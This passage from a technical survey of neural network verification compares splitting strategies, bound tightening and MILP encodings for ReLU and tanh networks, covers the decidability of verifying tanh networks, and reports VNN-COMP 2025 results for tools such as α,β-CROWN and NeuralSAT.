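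Halving the interval of one input helps very little, though, when many inputs are free to vary. If all inputs contribute equally to a weighted sum, halving one interval narrows the sum's range by 10% with five inputs but only 0.06% with 784 pixels. Halving every interval would divide the input region into 32 parts for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this "curse of dimensionality" as its reason for splitting on neurons instead. Splitting on a neuron removes that neuron's error completely, no matter how many inputs feed into it.

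Verifiers that split inputs therefore share DeepGO's main weakness. It usually affects them less because they use the network's weights, so a single linear bound can decide the property over a whole box of inputs that DeepGO would have to sample.

### From ReluVal to α,β-CROWN

ReluVal (2018) was an early verifier that split inputs. According to Bunel and colleagues, it used gradients to choose which input to split and bounded neurons with linear expressions in the inputs rather than plain intervals. Its successor, Neurify, split on neurons instead.

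Bunel and colleagues built several verifiers of both kinds and tested them on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and two hours per property. Reluplex solved 79.26%. The best new method, BaBSB, solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. The comparison slightly favours the new methods because they used a commercial linear-program solver, while Reluplex used a free one.

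BaBSB quickly estimates how much splitting each input would improve the bound, then splits the input with the largest estimated improvement. This produced about a tenth as many cases as always halving the widest interval. Whether to split inputs or neurons mattered much less, since a simple neuron-splitting version, reluBaB, performed almost as well as the simple input-splitting one.

Tighter bounds also made a large difference. reluBaB used the same kind of split and the same triangles as an older tool, Planet, but recalculated every neuron's range after each split. It solved far more properties, although it took an average of 1.69 seconds per case, compared with 0.0015 for Planet and 0.30 for Reluplex.

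On larger networks, recalculating everything took too long. Bunel and colleagues also tested convolutional digit classifiers with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLU neurons, where all 784 pixels could vary. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and at least 2 seconds on the larger one. They limited a first test to easy properties that a MILP solver could settle within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB solved none in that time, and BaBSB solved only some.

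BaBSR, the method that did well, splits on neurons and accepts looser ranges. It scores each unstable neuron by how much splitting it would probably improve the output bound, and computes all the scores in a single backward pass through the network. BaBSR clearly beat the MILP solver on the larger network, but the MILP solver was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller one, perhaps because BaBSR's scores become less reliable after many splits.

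α,β-CROWN replaces the linear programs with bound propagation, which a graphics processor can run on many cases at once. It can split either inputs or neurons. For neuron splits it needs an extra step, since the basic method only considers the input box and can lose the information that a split provides.

In the example, suppose the verifier had split on q instead of p. In the case where q is off, x is at most 1 and y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. Over the original interval from −1 to 3, this bound is still 3. β-CROWN adds a term that can't be negative in this case:

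y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 + β(1 − x), with β ≥ 0.

When β = 3/4, the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 1.5. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the verifier optimizes the β values and the slopes α together.

NeuralSAT treats each neuron's on/off state as a true/false variable and uses bound propagation to detect contradictions. It learns rules from these contradictions, much as PICID later did with Marabou.

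### Clipping and other recent refinements

The bound of 1.5 in the last example is still too high because the upper line for p covers values of x up to 3. If the verifier uses x ≤ 1 to update the range of p, the line becomes (x + 1)/2 and the bound falls to 1, which is enough.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, explain that existing implementations usually calculate the ranges of hidden neurons once and keep them, because recalculating them for each case takes too long. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per case, while their method takes 0.3 seconds. It uses the conditions from earlier splits to shrink the input box, then evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box.

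Relaxed clipping uses conditions on the inputs to narrow each input's interval. Complete clipping, a slower variant, applies the conditions directly to the bounds of selected neurons. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping narrows both intervals to between 0 and 0.5, which still gives an upper bound of 1 for a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂. Complete clipping finds the correct maximum of 0.5.

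Clipping also helps with input splits. If the linear bound proves the property on part of a box, the verifier can cut off that part and continue with the rest.

The next table shows the effect on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits inputs. The `lsnc` benchmark covers the stability of neural controllers, and `nn4sys` contains networks for computer systems such as databases. Times are totals for the properties each version proved.

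| Benchmark | Version | Cases | Seconds | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | no clipping | 7.15 million | 281 | 138 |
| | relaxed, after each split | 2.56 million | 150 | 139 |
| | complete | 1.53 million | 169 | 139 |
| `lsnc` | no clipping | 142 million | 115 | 40 |
| | relaxed, after each split | 66 million | 98 | 40 |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 | 40 |
| `nn4sys` | no clipping | 4.44 million | 1,581 | 194 |
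| | relaxed, after each split | 2.30 million | 1,166 | 194 |
| | complete | 2.14 million | 2,846 | 194 |

Verification time depends on the work per case as well as the number of cases. On `nn4sys`, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, because each case took more work. The times without clipping come from a competition report, so differences in hardware may also affect the comparison.

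ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Proving 139 properties took 150 seconds in total, or about 1.1 seconds each, while Reluplex had needed hours for some of them in 2017. If the case counts and times cover the same properties, α,β-CROWN processed about 25,000 cases per second without clipping. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds for a single case. Modern tools can therefore process many more cases, as long as each one needs only quick, parallel calculations.

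Some problems remain slow to verify even with few inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested stability properties of a simulated quadrotor over large ranges of states. α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. With complete clipping, verification took about 22 hours and required 1.1 billion cases. A version of the problem with a larger region took 29 hours with complete clipping.

Other recent work tries to avoid splits by bounding several neurons together. In the example, q can be on only if p is on, but separate triangles for p and q do not capture this connection. A relaxation that describes the possible pairs of p and q exactly would give the true maximum of 1 without a split. These descriptions become very large with many neurons, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses them only partially.

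### A controlled study on digits

The benchmarks behind these results differ in several ways at once, so the results don't show which property of a network makes verification hard. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) therefore designed PCAMNIST, a set of problems that varies one factor at a time.

The networks had to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Their inputs came from principal component analysis (PCA), which converts each image into a list of numbers, ordered by how much of the variation between images each one captures. Keeping only the first k numbers gives a network with k inputs. The query was whether any allowed input could make the score for "odd" exceed the score for "even" by more than a given amount. Changing this amount changes the margin, which is how far the property is from the boundary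 between true and false.

| Factor | Standard value | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 |
| Neurons per layer | 25 | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 |
| Layers | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Margin | 1,000 | from −10,000 (clearly false) to 10,000 (clearly true) |

The study compared Reluplex, Planet, MILP encodings and the branch-and-bound methods, again with a two-hour limit per problem. In the 2017 version, no tool solved more than half of the 27 problems.

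More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins made the problems harder for almost every tool. The MILP method was less consistent, possibly because its solver changes strategy with problem size. Bunel and colleagues conclude that hard properties seem to be inherently hard, not just hard for one solver. They draw no conclusion about depth in their discussion.

The example with p and q shows the effect of the margin. Without a split, the verifier gets an upper bound of 1.5 on y, which is enough to prove that y never reaches 1.6, but it has to split to prove that y never reaches 1.2.

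Extra inputs add no on/off choices, so they probably made the problems harder by leaving more neurons unstable. This would also explain why extra inputs slowed Reluplex and SHERLOCK somewhat on random networks.

The study is small, however, with only one network trained per setting. The networks also learned different functions, with test accuracy of 87.3% for 5 inputs and 98.8% for 100. The same margin of 1,000 may be easier to prove for one function than for another.

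The tools did differ on another set of 81 artificial problems, in which the neurons within a layer were highly correlated. The MILP method did best and the two input-splitting methods did worst, even though the networks had only 5 to 25 inputs. When neurons are correlated, fixing one also narrows the ranges of many others, which favours splitting on neurons. Input splitting is therefore worth trying when a problem has few free inputs, but it may not be faster.

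### Unstable neurons matter more than neurons

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified a network with 107,496 ReLU neurons, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. They used a MILP, like SHERLOCK, but gave each neuron its own lower and upper limits l and u instead of one large constant M. With t = 1 for on and t = 0 for off, the constraints are

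z ≥ 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≤ ut,  z ≤ a − l(1 − t).

If t can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints give exactly the triangle. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no binary variable.

Their verifier first calculates each neuron's limits with interval arithmetic, which is fast, and solves a linear program only if the neuron still appears unstable. It also takes into account from the start that the pixels can change only slightly. On a digit classifier with 4,804 neurons, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. When the verifier ignored the small input region while calculating the limits, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of cases from 2 to 650. With symmetric limits −M and M for each neuron, the verifier took 4,598 seconds, most of it spent calculating limits.

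Tjeng and colleagues tested networks trained for robustness in different ways. Adversarial training uses images altered by an attack. Certified training minimizes a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case error, computed with a linear program (LP) or a semidefinite program (SDP), a more general kind of optimization problem. In the next table, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 in the digit images and up to 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 photographs. "Labels excluded" is the average number of the nine other labels that the bounds ruled out before the main search.

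| Network | Training | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Labels excluded | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | certified (SDP) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Digits, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Digits, small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Digits, large convolutional | certified (LP) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
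| CIFAR-10, residual network | certified (LP) | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. The network with 500 neurons took 20 times as long as the one with 107,496 neurons.

Verification time doesn't depend only on the number of unstable neurons. The residual network had over six times as many as the 500-neuron network but was still much faster to verify. For at least half of the images, the initial bounds were enough to decide the result, so the solver didn't need to search. Unstable neurons only cause splits if their combined error is large enough to leave the result undecided.

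The largest network misclassified 72.93% of the unchanged test images, and Tjeng and colleagues proved only about 22% to be both correctly classified and robust. Their result shows that a complete verifier can handle 100,000 neurons when most of them are stable, but this network would have had little practical use.

Image classifiers are still much harder to verify than ACAS Xu. The next table shows how many images Zhou and colleagues proved robust in 2025 using neuron splits. BICCOS, which they combined with clipping, adds inequalities that link several neurons. The upper limit is the largest share of images that could be proved robust, presumably because attacks have already found counterexamples for the rest.

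| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel changes up to 0.3 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained network | 47.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The digit benchmark is nearly settled. On CIFAR-100, the answer is still unknown for 18.5% of the images.

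### How width and depth create unstable neurons

The effect of the region's width is easiest to calculate in the first layer. Let s be a neuron's weighted sum at the centre of the region, and suppose each input can change by at most r. The sum then ranges from

s − r × (sum of the absolute weights) to s + r × (sum of the absolute weights).

If s is 0.6 and the absolute weights add up to 5, the neuron is always on for r up to 0.12 and unstable beyond that. Each neuron has its own threshold, so more of them become unstable as the region widens. In the small network with certified training for changes of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues saw the number of unstable neurons rise sharply once they allowed changes above 0.102.

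Errors in the bounds also accumulate with depth. Suppose the absolute-value network, with x between −1 and 1, gains a second-layer neuron whose input is f₁ + f₂ − 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds f₁ + f₂ by 2, so it gives the neuron's input a range from −1.5 to 0.5 and classes the neuron as unstable. Linear bounds give the true maximum of f₁ + f₂, which is 1, so the input is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always off.

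In deep networks, small errors in the bounds on neuron values can grow large. If the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 3, interval arithmetic can triple the width of the ranges at each layer, making them 729 times as wide after six layers. Linear bounds usually widen more slowly, but they also lose some accuracy at every unstable neuron. Bunel and colleagues found that recalculating the ranges on smaller regions improved the bounds more for the deep ACAS Xu networks than for a shallow network.

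### Training networks to be easier to verify

Robust training pushes the weighted sums away from zero on the allowed regions and so keeps neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues verified four networks with the same 4,804-neuron architecture. Each had gone through certified training for a different pixel change, and they verified it for that change:

| Allowed change per pixel | Unstable neurons | Seconds per image | Error on unchanged images |
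|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 3.5 | 1.89% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 7.3 | 4.23% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 5.1 | 11.40% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 5.1 | 26.13% |

The region became four times as wide in each direction, but the number of unstable neurons rose by less than half. Limiting this rise made the network less accurate, and at 0.4 it misclassified about a quarter of the unaltered images.

Even at 0.1, certified training trades some accuracy for easier verification. The adversarially trained network with the same architecture misclassified only 0.96% of unchanged images, about half as many as the network with certified training. But the verifier ran out of time on some images, so it could only place the adversarially trained network's error rate under attack between 4.21% and 7.21%. It settled every image for the network with certified training and found an exact error rate of 4.38%. An engineer who needs a proof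 may prefer this slightly less accurate network.

Removing small weights can also make verification faster. Tjeng and colleagues took the slow 500-neuron network, set its smallest weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the output weights reduced the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. The error on unchanged images rose only slightly, from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the first-layer weights cut the time to 22 seconds but raised the error to 4.93%. They also proposed adding a term to the training objective that directly rewards stable neurons.

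## What can be verified exactly about a tanh network?

No known verifier is guaranteed to settle every question about a tanh network, even with unlimited time. In principle, a verifier can still prove every true statement that holds with some margin and compute an output range to within any tolerance. This difference from ReLU networks exists even for a single neuron.

### Splitting a neuron leaves a curve

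Reluplex and SHERLOCK rely on a ReLU neuron being linear once it is fixed as on or off. Tanh is curved on every interval, so no finite set of linear pieces describes it. Splitting a tanh neuron's input interval still leaves a curve in each half, which neither the simplex method nor a MILP can represent exactly.

Take a tanh neuron whose weighted sum lies between −2 and 2. Since tanh(2) is about 0.964, the straight line between the two ends of the curve has a slope of 0.482. Two lines with this slope enclose the curve:

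0.482x − 0.283 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.482x + 0.283.

The vertical gap between the two bounds is 0.565. Splitting the interval at 0 cuts the gap exactly in half, to 0.283, on each side. Between 0 and 2, the curve only bends downwards, so it stays above the line through its ends. This improves the lower bound to 0.482x, while the upper bound stays the same. Between −2 and 0, the upper bound improves in the same way and the lower bound stays the same.

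The next table shows further splits, with a ReLU neuron for comparison. Both lines are always parallel to the line through the ends of the curve.

| Input interval | Gap for ReLU | Gap for tanh |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 0.565 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.283 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.043 |

The tanh neuron starts with a smaller gap than the ReLU neuron, but only the ReLU neuron's gap ever reaches zero. The halving at the first split slightly overstates the benefit of splitting, because a steeper pair of lines, with a slope of about 0.58, encloses the whole tanh curve with a gap of 0.40. Compared with that pair, the split reduces the gap by 29%.

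On short intervals, halving the width divides the gap by about four, so a few splits can make it very small. But a tanh neuron can need repeated splits on the same branch, so the number of neurons doesn't limit the depth of the search tree. It does in a ReLU network, where a verifier never has to split a neuron more than once on a branch.

### An open question about the exponential function

Whether these never-ending splits matter depends on the query. Suppose we ask whether an output can reach c. If its true maximum is above c, a fine enough search finds an input whose output exceeds c. If the maximum is below c, fine enough bounds prove that the output can't reach c. The difficult case is when the maximum is exactly c.

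With tanh in place of ReLU, the absolute-value network computes tanh(x) + tanh(−x), which is 0 for every x. A verifier that calculates with bounds may find that the output is at most 0.001, then at most 0.000001, and so on, without ever determining whether it can be greater than 0. A person can see that the two terms cancel, but no known method recognizes every such coincidence in larger networks.

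Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this to an open problem in logic. A set of statements is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether each statement in it is true. Statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable. The open problem, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, is whether statements that also use the exponential function are decidable.

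An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify tanh networks, because we can replace each neuron y = tanh(x) with the equation

(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) · y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues show how to express the exponential function and multiplication with activation functions. They use tanh, the sigmoid function σ (a similar S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) and NLReLU, a rarely used function defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

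σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

Logarithms can be used to define multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b). Verifying networks that may contain all of these functions is therefore decidable if and only if Tarski's arithmetic is decidable.

This direction needs NLReLU, and the paper lists removing it as future work. For networks that use just tanh, the paper shows only that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem, so verification might be decidable for them even if Tarski's arithmetic is not.

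With a single hidden layer it is decidable, a result that Isac and colleagues credit to earlier work. A substitution shows why. If we write t for e²ˣ, then

tanh(x) = (t − 1)/(t + 1) and tanh(2x) = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1).

Whether tanh(2x) − tanh(x) can reach 0.3 thus becomes a question about polynomials in t, which known algorithms can answer. A second hidden layer would apply the exponential function to tanh(x) itself, and the result would no longer be a polynomial in t.

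### What a tolerance changes

Ties stop being a problem if the verifier may answer either way when the output comes very close to c. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define two possible answers for such a solver. For our query they mean:

- "unsat": the output cannot reach c.
- "δ-sat": the output can reach c − δ.

If the largest output lies between c − δ and c, "unsat" and "δ-sat" are both true and the solver may return either. Since the query describes the unsafe case, "unsat" is a full proof of safety. Only "δ-sat" is approximate, because it may refer to an input that is nearly unsafe.

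Gao and colleagues prove that this version is decidable when every variable has a bounded range. Applied to a network, their proof uses a grid so fine that the output changes by less than δ/4 between any input and the nearest grid point. The procedure calculates the output at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If any result is at least c − δ/2, the true output there is above c − δ, so the answer is "δ-sat". Otherwise, the true output is below c − 3δ/8 at every grid point and below c − δ/8 everywhere else, so the answer is "unsat".

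The grid grows exponentially with the number of free inputs, as in DeepGO's worst case. Gao and colleagues also prove that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete for formulas with exponential and trigonometric functions. Isac and colleagues cite the DeepGO paper by Ruan and colleagues for a similar result about networks. Ruan and colleagues' proof has gaps, as the section on theory explained, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

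A tolerance on one output is enough to cover more complicated properties. Isac and colleagues turn any combination of linear conditions on the outputs into the question whether a single output can reach 0, by adding a few neurons to the end of the network. To require that both a and b are at least 0, for example, they add

−max(0, −a) − max(0, −b),

which reaches 0 only if both conditions hold.

### dReal and the splitting of inputs

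The best-known solver of this kind is dReal, which *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes as a practical tool built on the theory of Gao and colleagues. Such solvers narrow the interval of each variable as far as the constraints allow. For instance, if y = tanh(x) must be at least 0.5, x must be at least 0.549. When they can't narrow any interval further, they split one in half and continue with both halves.

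This approach takes more computation with more free inputs, because there are more intervals to split, and with a larger network, because the formulas are longer and the intervals looser. If every neuron has its own equation, the tolerance applies to each equation, and the errors can build up. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 3. An error of δ in the first layer can then grow to 4δ in the second, 13δ in the third and 364δ in the sixth. With δ = 0.001, the error in the sixth layer can reach 0.364, which is large for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

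In practice, dReal is much slower than the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) compares them on neural controllers. The task is to prove that a system settles by showing that a function of its state, called a Lyapunov function, always decreases along the system's path. On systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times as fast. On a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, dReal returned no answer. The comparison used a version of α,β-CROWN extended in the paper with tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, so an unmodified version might have had a smaller lead.

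For these problems, α,β-CROWN splits the input box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the verifier only needs an upper and a lower linear bound for each operation in a formula, so it can handle tanh, sine or a product of two variables in the same way as ReLU. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. Each box takes longer to bound if the network is larger, but the number of boxes depends mainly on the number of inputs.

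The number of inputs still limits what can be proved. In the 2025 comparison, the full stability condition could not be proved for any of the three systems with six state variables. For these, the paper used an attack that searches for violations, and for a drone with twelve state variables it simulated more than a million trajectories. Neither method proves that the condition holds. The condition is also hard to prove because it multiplies many uncertain quantities together, and linear bounds on products are loose.

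Stability proofs also show that ties occur in real applications. At the point where the system comes to rest, the Lyapunov function stays constant, so no bound can prove that it decreases there. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) has α,β-CROWN preferentially split the box at this point, because the condition is close to a tie around it. In one example, Li and colleagues accept violations smaller than one millionth. The 2025 paper instead leaves out a small region around the resting point and proves that the system enters it and stays there. An engineer may find this guarantee more useful than a tolerance on an abstract function.

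### Replacing tanh with linear pieces

A MILP can handle tanh if we replace the curve with short line segments and add an error margin wide enough to contain the curve, as SHERLOCK's developers proposed in 2018. Between −2 and 2, about 13 segments of equal width keep the gap between the segments and the curve below 0.01. Making the gap a hundred times smaller takes ten times as many segments.

As with ReLU, the computation required grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of inputs, but tanh networks require more of it. With one binary variable per segment, a network with six layers of 250 tanh neurons would need 19,500 binary variables, compared with 1,500 for a ReLU network of the same size. Neurons whose inputs vary little need fewer segments, so computing good bounds beforehand can considerably reduce the number of variables.

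The margins build up from layer to layer, as dReal's tolerances do. A gap of 0.01 means an error of up to 0.005 on either side of a middle line. If each neuron's absolute weights again add up to 3, the error can reach 1.82 in the sixth layer, nearly the whole range of tanh. Keeping it within 0.01 there would take about 170 segments per neuron. This is pessimistic because real errors partly cancel, but a verifier has to allow for the full error unless it can prove that the error is smaller. Li and colleagues consider MILP methods suitable only for problems with a specific structure, such as relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type activations.

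### Splitting tanh neurons with GenBaB

GenBaB splits a neuron's interval only where the search requires it, instead of using a fixed set of segments. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as an extension of α,β-CROWN's branch and bound.

The best place to split a tanh neuron depends on its input interval, whereas the only sensible place to split a ReLU is 0. Suppose a tanh neuron's input lies between 0 and 10. The curve is almost flat beyond 3, so a split at the midpoint, 5, leaves nearly all the curvature in the lower half. If the bounds are parallel lines, as before, the area between them is about 3.0 after a split at 5 and about 0.8 after a split at 2. GenBaB calculates good splitting points in advance for many intervals and stores them in a table. Building the table took 55 seconds for a tanh network,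 and GenBaB can reuse it for every query on that network.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by scoring the possible splits, as BaBSR does for ReLU. It saves time by reusing the linear bounds from the first pass instead of working back through all the earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues tested whether image classifiers give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. The digit images have 784 free inputs and the CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072. The table shows how many of 100 images each version proved robust. "Possible" excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample.

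| Images | Tanh network | Change per pixel | No splitting | GenBaB | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Digits | 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Digits | 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Digits | small convolutional | 0.005 | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 | 1/255 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 100 | 1/255 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 selection was deliberately hard, excluding images that a simple bounding method could already verify. The search was limited to 300 seconds per image.

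DeepGO could not search 784 or 3,072 dimensions, so GenBaB extends what can be verified for tanh networks with many inputs. But these networks are small, and many images remain undecided. On the 6 × 100 digit network, splitting settled no additional images. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose, perhaps because the network was not trained for robustness.

The difficulty of verification depends on the number of neurons, but not in a simple way. For CIFAR-10, GenBaB verified 58 images on a sigmoid network with 4 layers of 100 neurons and 24 on one with 4 layers of 500. Going from 4 to 6 layers of 100 neurons reduced the number of verified images from 49 to 10 for tanh but raised it from 58 to 64 for sigmoid. Each network had its own selection of images, so these figures only roughly show the effect of size.

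Choosing which neuron to split mattered more than choosing where to split it. On the 4 × 100 tanh network, splitting in the middle with an older rule for picking neurons verified 34 images. The new rule raised this to 48, and the table of splitting points added one more.

VeriNet, which also splits tanh and sigmoid neurons, proved 31, 30 and 16 images robust on the first three of the digit networks. PRIMA, which bounds several neurons together and doesn't split, proved 61, 68 and 52. An extension of Marabou handles sigmoid. Its published results list 96 of 100 images as robust on a 9 × 100 sigmoid network, but an attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at least four of the claimed proofs must be wrong.

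The standard tool, α,β-CROWN, now includes GenBaB and supports tanh and sigmoid, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### Why smoothness doesn't help DeepGO

DeepGO's cost grows with the number of free inputs for tanh networks, as it does for ReLU networks. In Xu and colleagues' timings, the 6 × 250 tanh and ReLU networks with two inputs took nearly the same time, even though tanh is smooth and ReLU has kinks.

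The important property is how steep the function can be within the box. A tanh network and a ReLU network with the same weights have the same product of layer norms, and a smooth function can be very steep. For example, tanh(10x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0. Steepness also depends on the region. Between 2 and 4, the slope of tanh is at most 0.071. A box that keeps most neurons in this flat part makes K small, as does a box that keeps ReLU neurons switched off.

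Smoothness can even make the search longer. For |x − 0.3| with x between 0 and 1, K = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, five well-placed evaluations were enough to prove the lower bound. With the same K and tolerance, the proof needs ten evaluations for (x − 0.3)², which a tanh network can approximate closely. This function is flat around its minimum, so many inputs have almost the smallest output and each evaluation there covers only a short interval. At a tolerance of 0.0005, the proof needs roughly 135 evaluations for (x − 0.3)² and about 14 for |x − 0.3|.

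DeepGO's sawtooth bound has to allow for the output dropping at the full slope K after every evaluation. A search that also had a limit on how sharply the function bends could use the function's smoothness to rule out a sudden drop between two points in a flat area.

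## Which verifier suits a given network today?

α,β-CROWN is the first verifier to try for most networks. It handles both ReLU and tanh and can split either inputs or neurons. According to its developers, Zhou and colleagues, it won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Other verifiers suit some networks better. Even complete verifiers sometimes return wrong results, so users also have to decide how carefully to check them.

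### The 2025 competition

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. The organisers ran them on 16 main benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the teams, and on 9 additional ones. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, with no extra points for fast answers. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

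The table shows the main results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The last column gives the total number of queries solved across the 16 main benchmarks, out of 2,699.

| Tool | Approach | Graphics processor | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | yes | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds, learned rules | yes | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
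| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | no | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons | yes | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | star sets | yes | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | star sets | no | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling, no proof | no | 593.3 | 1,439 |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that a tool fits around all the values a layer can take. nnenum's total is low partly because it was entered in only 11 of the 16 benchmarks.

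The ranking also depends on preparation, because the teams knew the benchmarks in advance and could adapt their settings to them. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed 4 of the 16 benchmarks. NeuralSAT still came second without any tuning, according to its developers. The order may have changed since. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced similar procedures for 2026, but the field grew to thirteen tools.

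Reluplex, SHERLOCK and DeepGO did not compete in either year. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not among the seven tools in 2025, although its team contributed a benchmark. Researchers still use Marabou; Davis et al. (2026), for example, tested their rule for choosing splits in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. SHERLOCK's basic method is available as an option in α,β-CROWN, which can compute tight bounds and then pass smaller networks to a MILP solver. DeepGO has no successor in the competition. The closest tool is SobolBox, which, like DeepGO, only runs the network at sampled points, but doesn't use a Lipschitz constant to bound the output between them.

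### Few inputs and many pixels

On ACAS Xu it hardly matters which of the leading tools a user picks. On image classifiers it matters a lot:

| Benchmark | Free inputs | Parameters | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
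| cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | – |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 153 | 152 | 148 | 23 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 | – |

α,β-CROWN left 124 of the 2,699 main queries open, and all of them concerned image classifiers. nnenum solved every ACAS Xu query but only 13% of those in the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven layers of 250 neurons.

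A small network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. The cersyve networks have less than a third as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet PyRAT did not resolve 4 of the 12 queries. These queries cover the whole state space of a control system, so the width of the region probably makes them hard.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that a simple bound calculation can verify, which makes them harder than a random selection. Their figures therefore don't measure the share of all images a tool could settle.

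Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. For example, take a neuron whose weighted sum a lies between 1 and 3. It is always on and outputs a. Two neurons can replace it, because

a = max(0, a − 2) − max(0, 2 − a) + 2,

and both of them are unstable. On 220 queries that included such networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. The original networks included ACAS Xu but also image classifiers, so we can't attribute all of nnenum's failures to the extra unstable neurons.

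### A comparison without tuning

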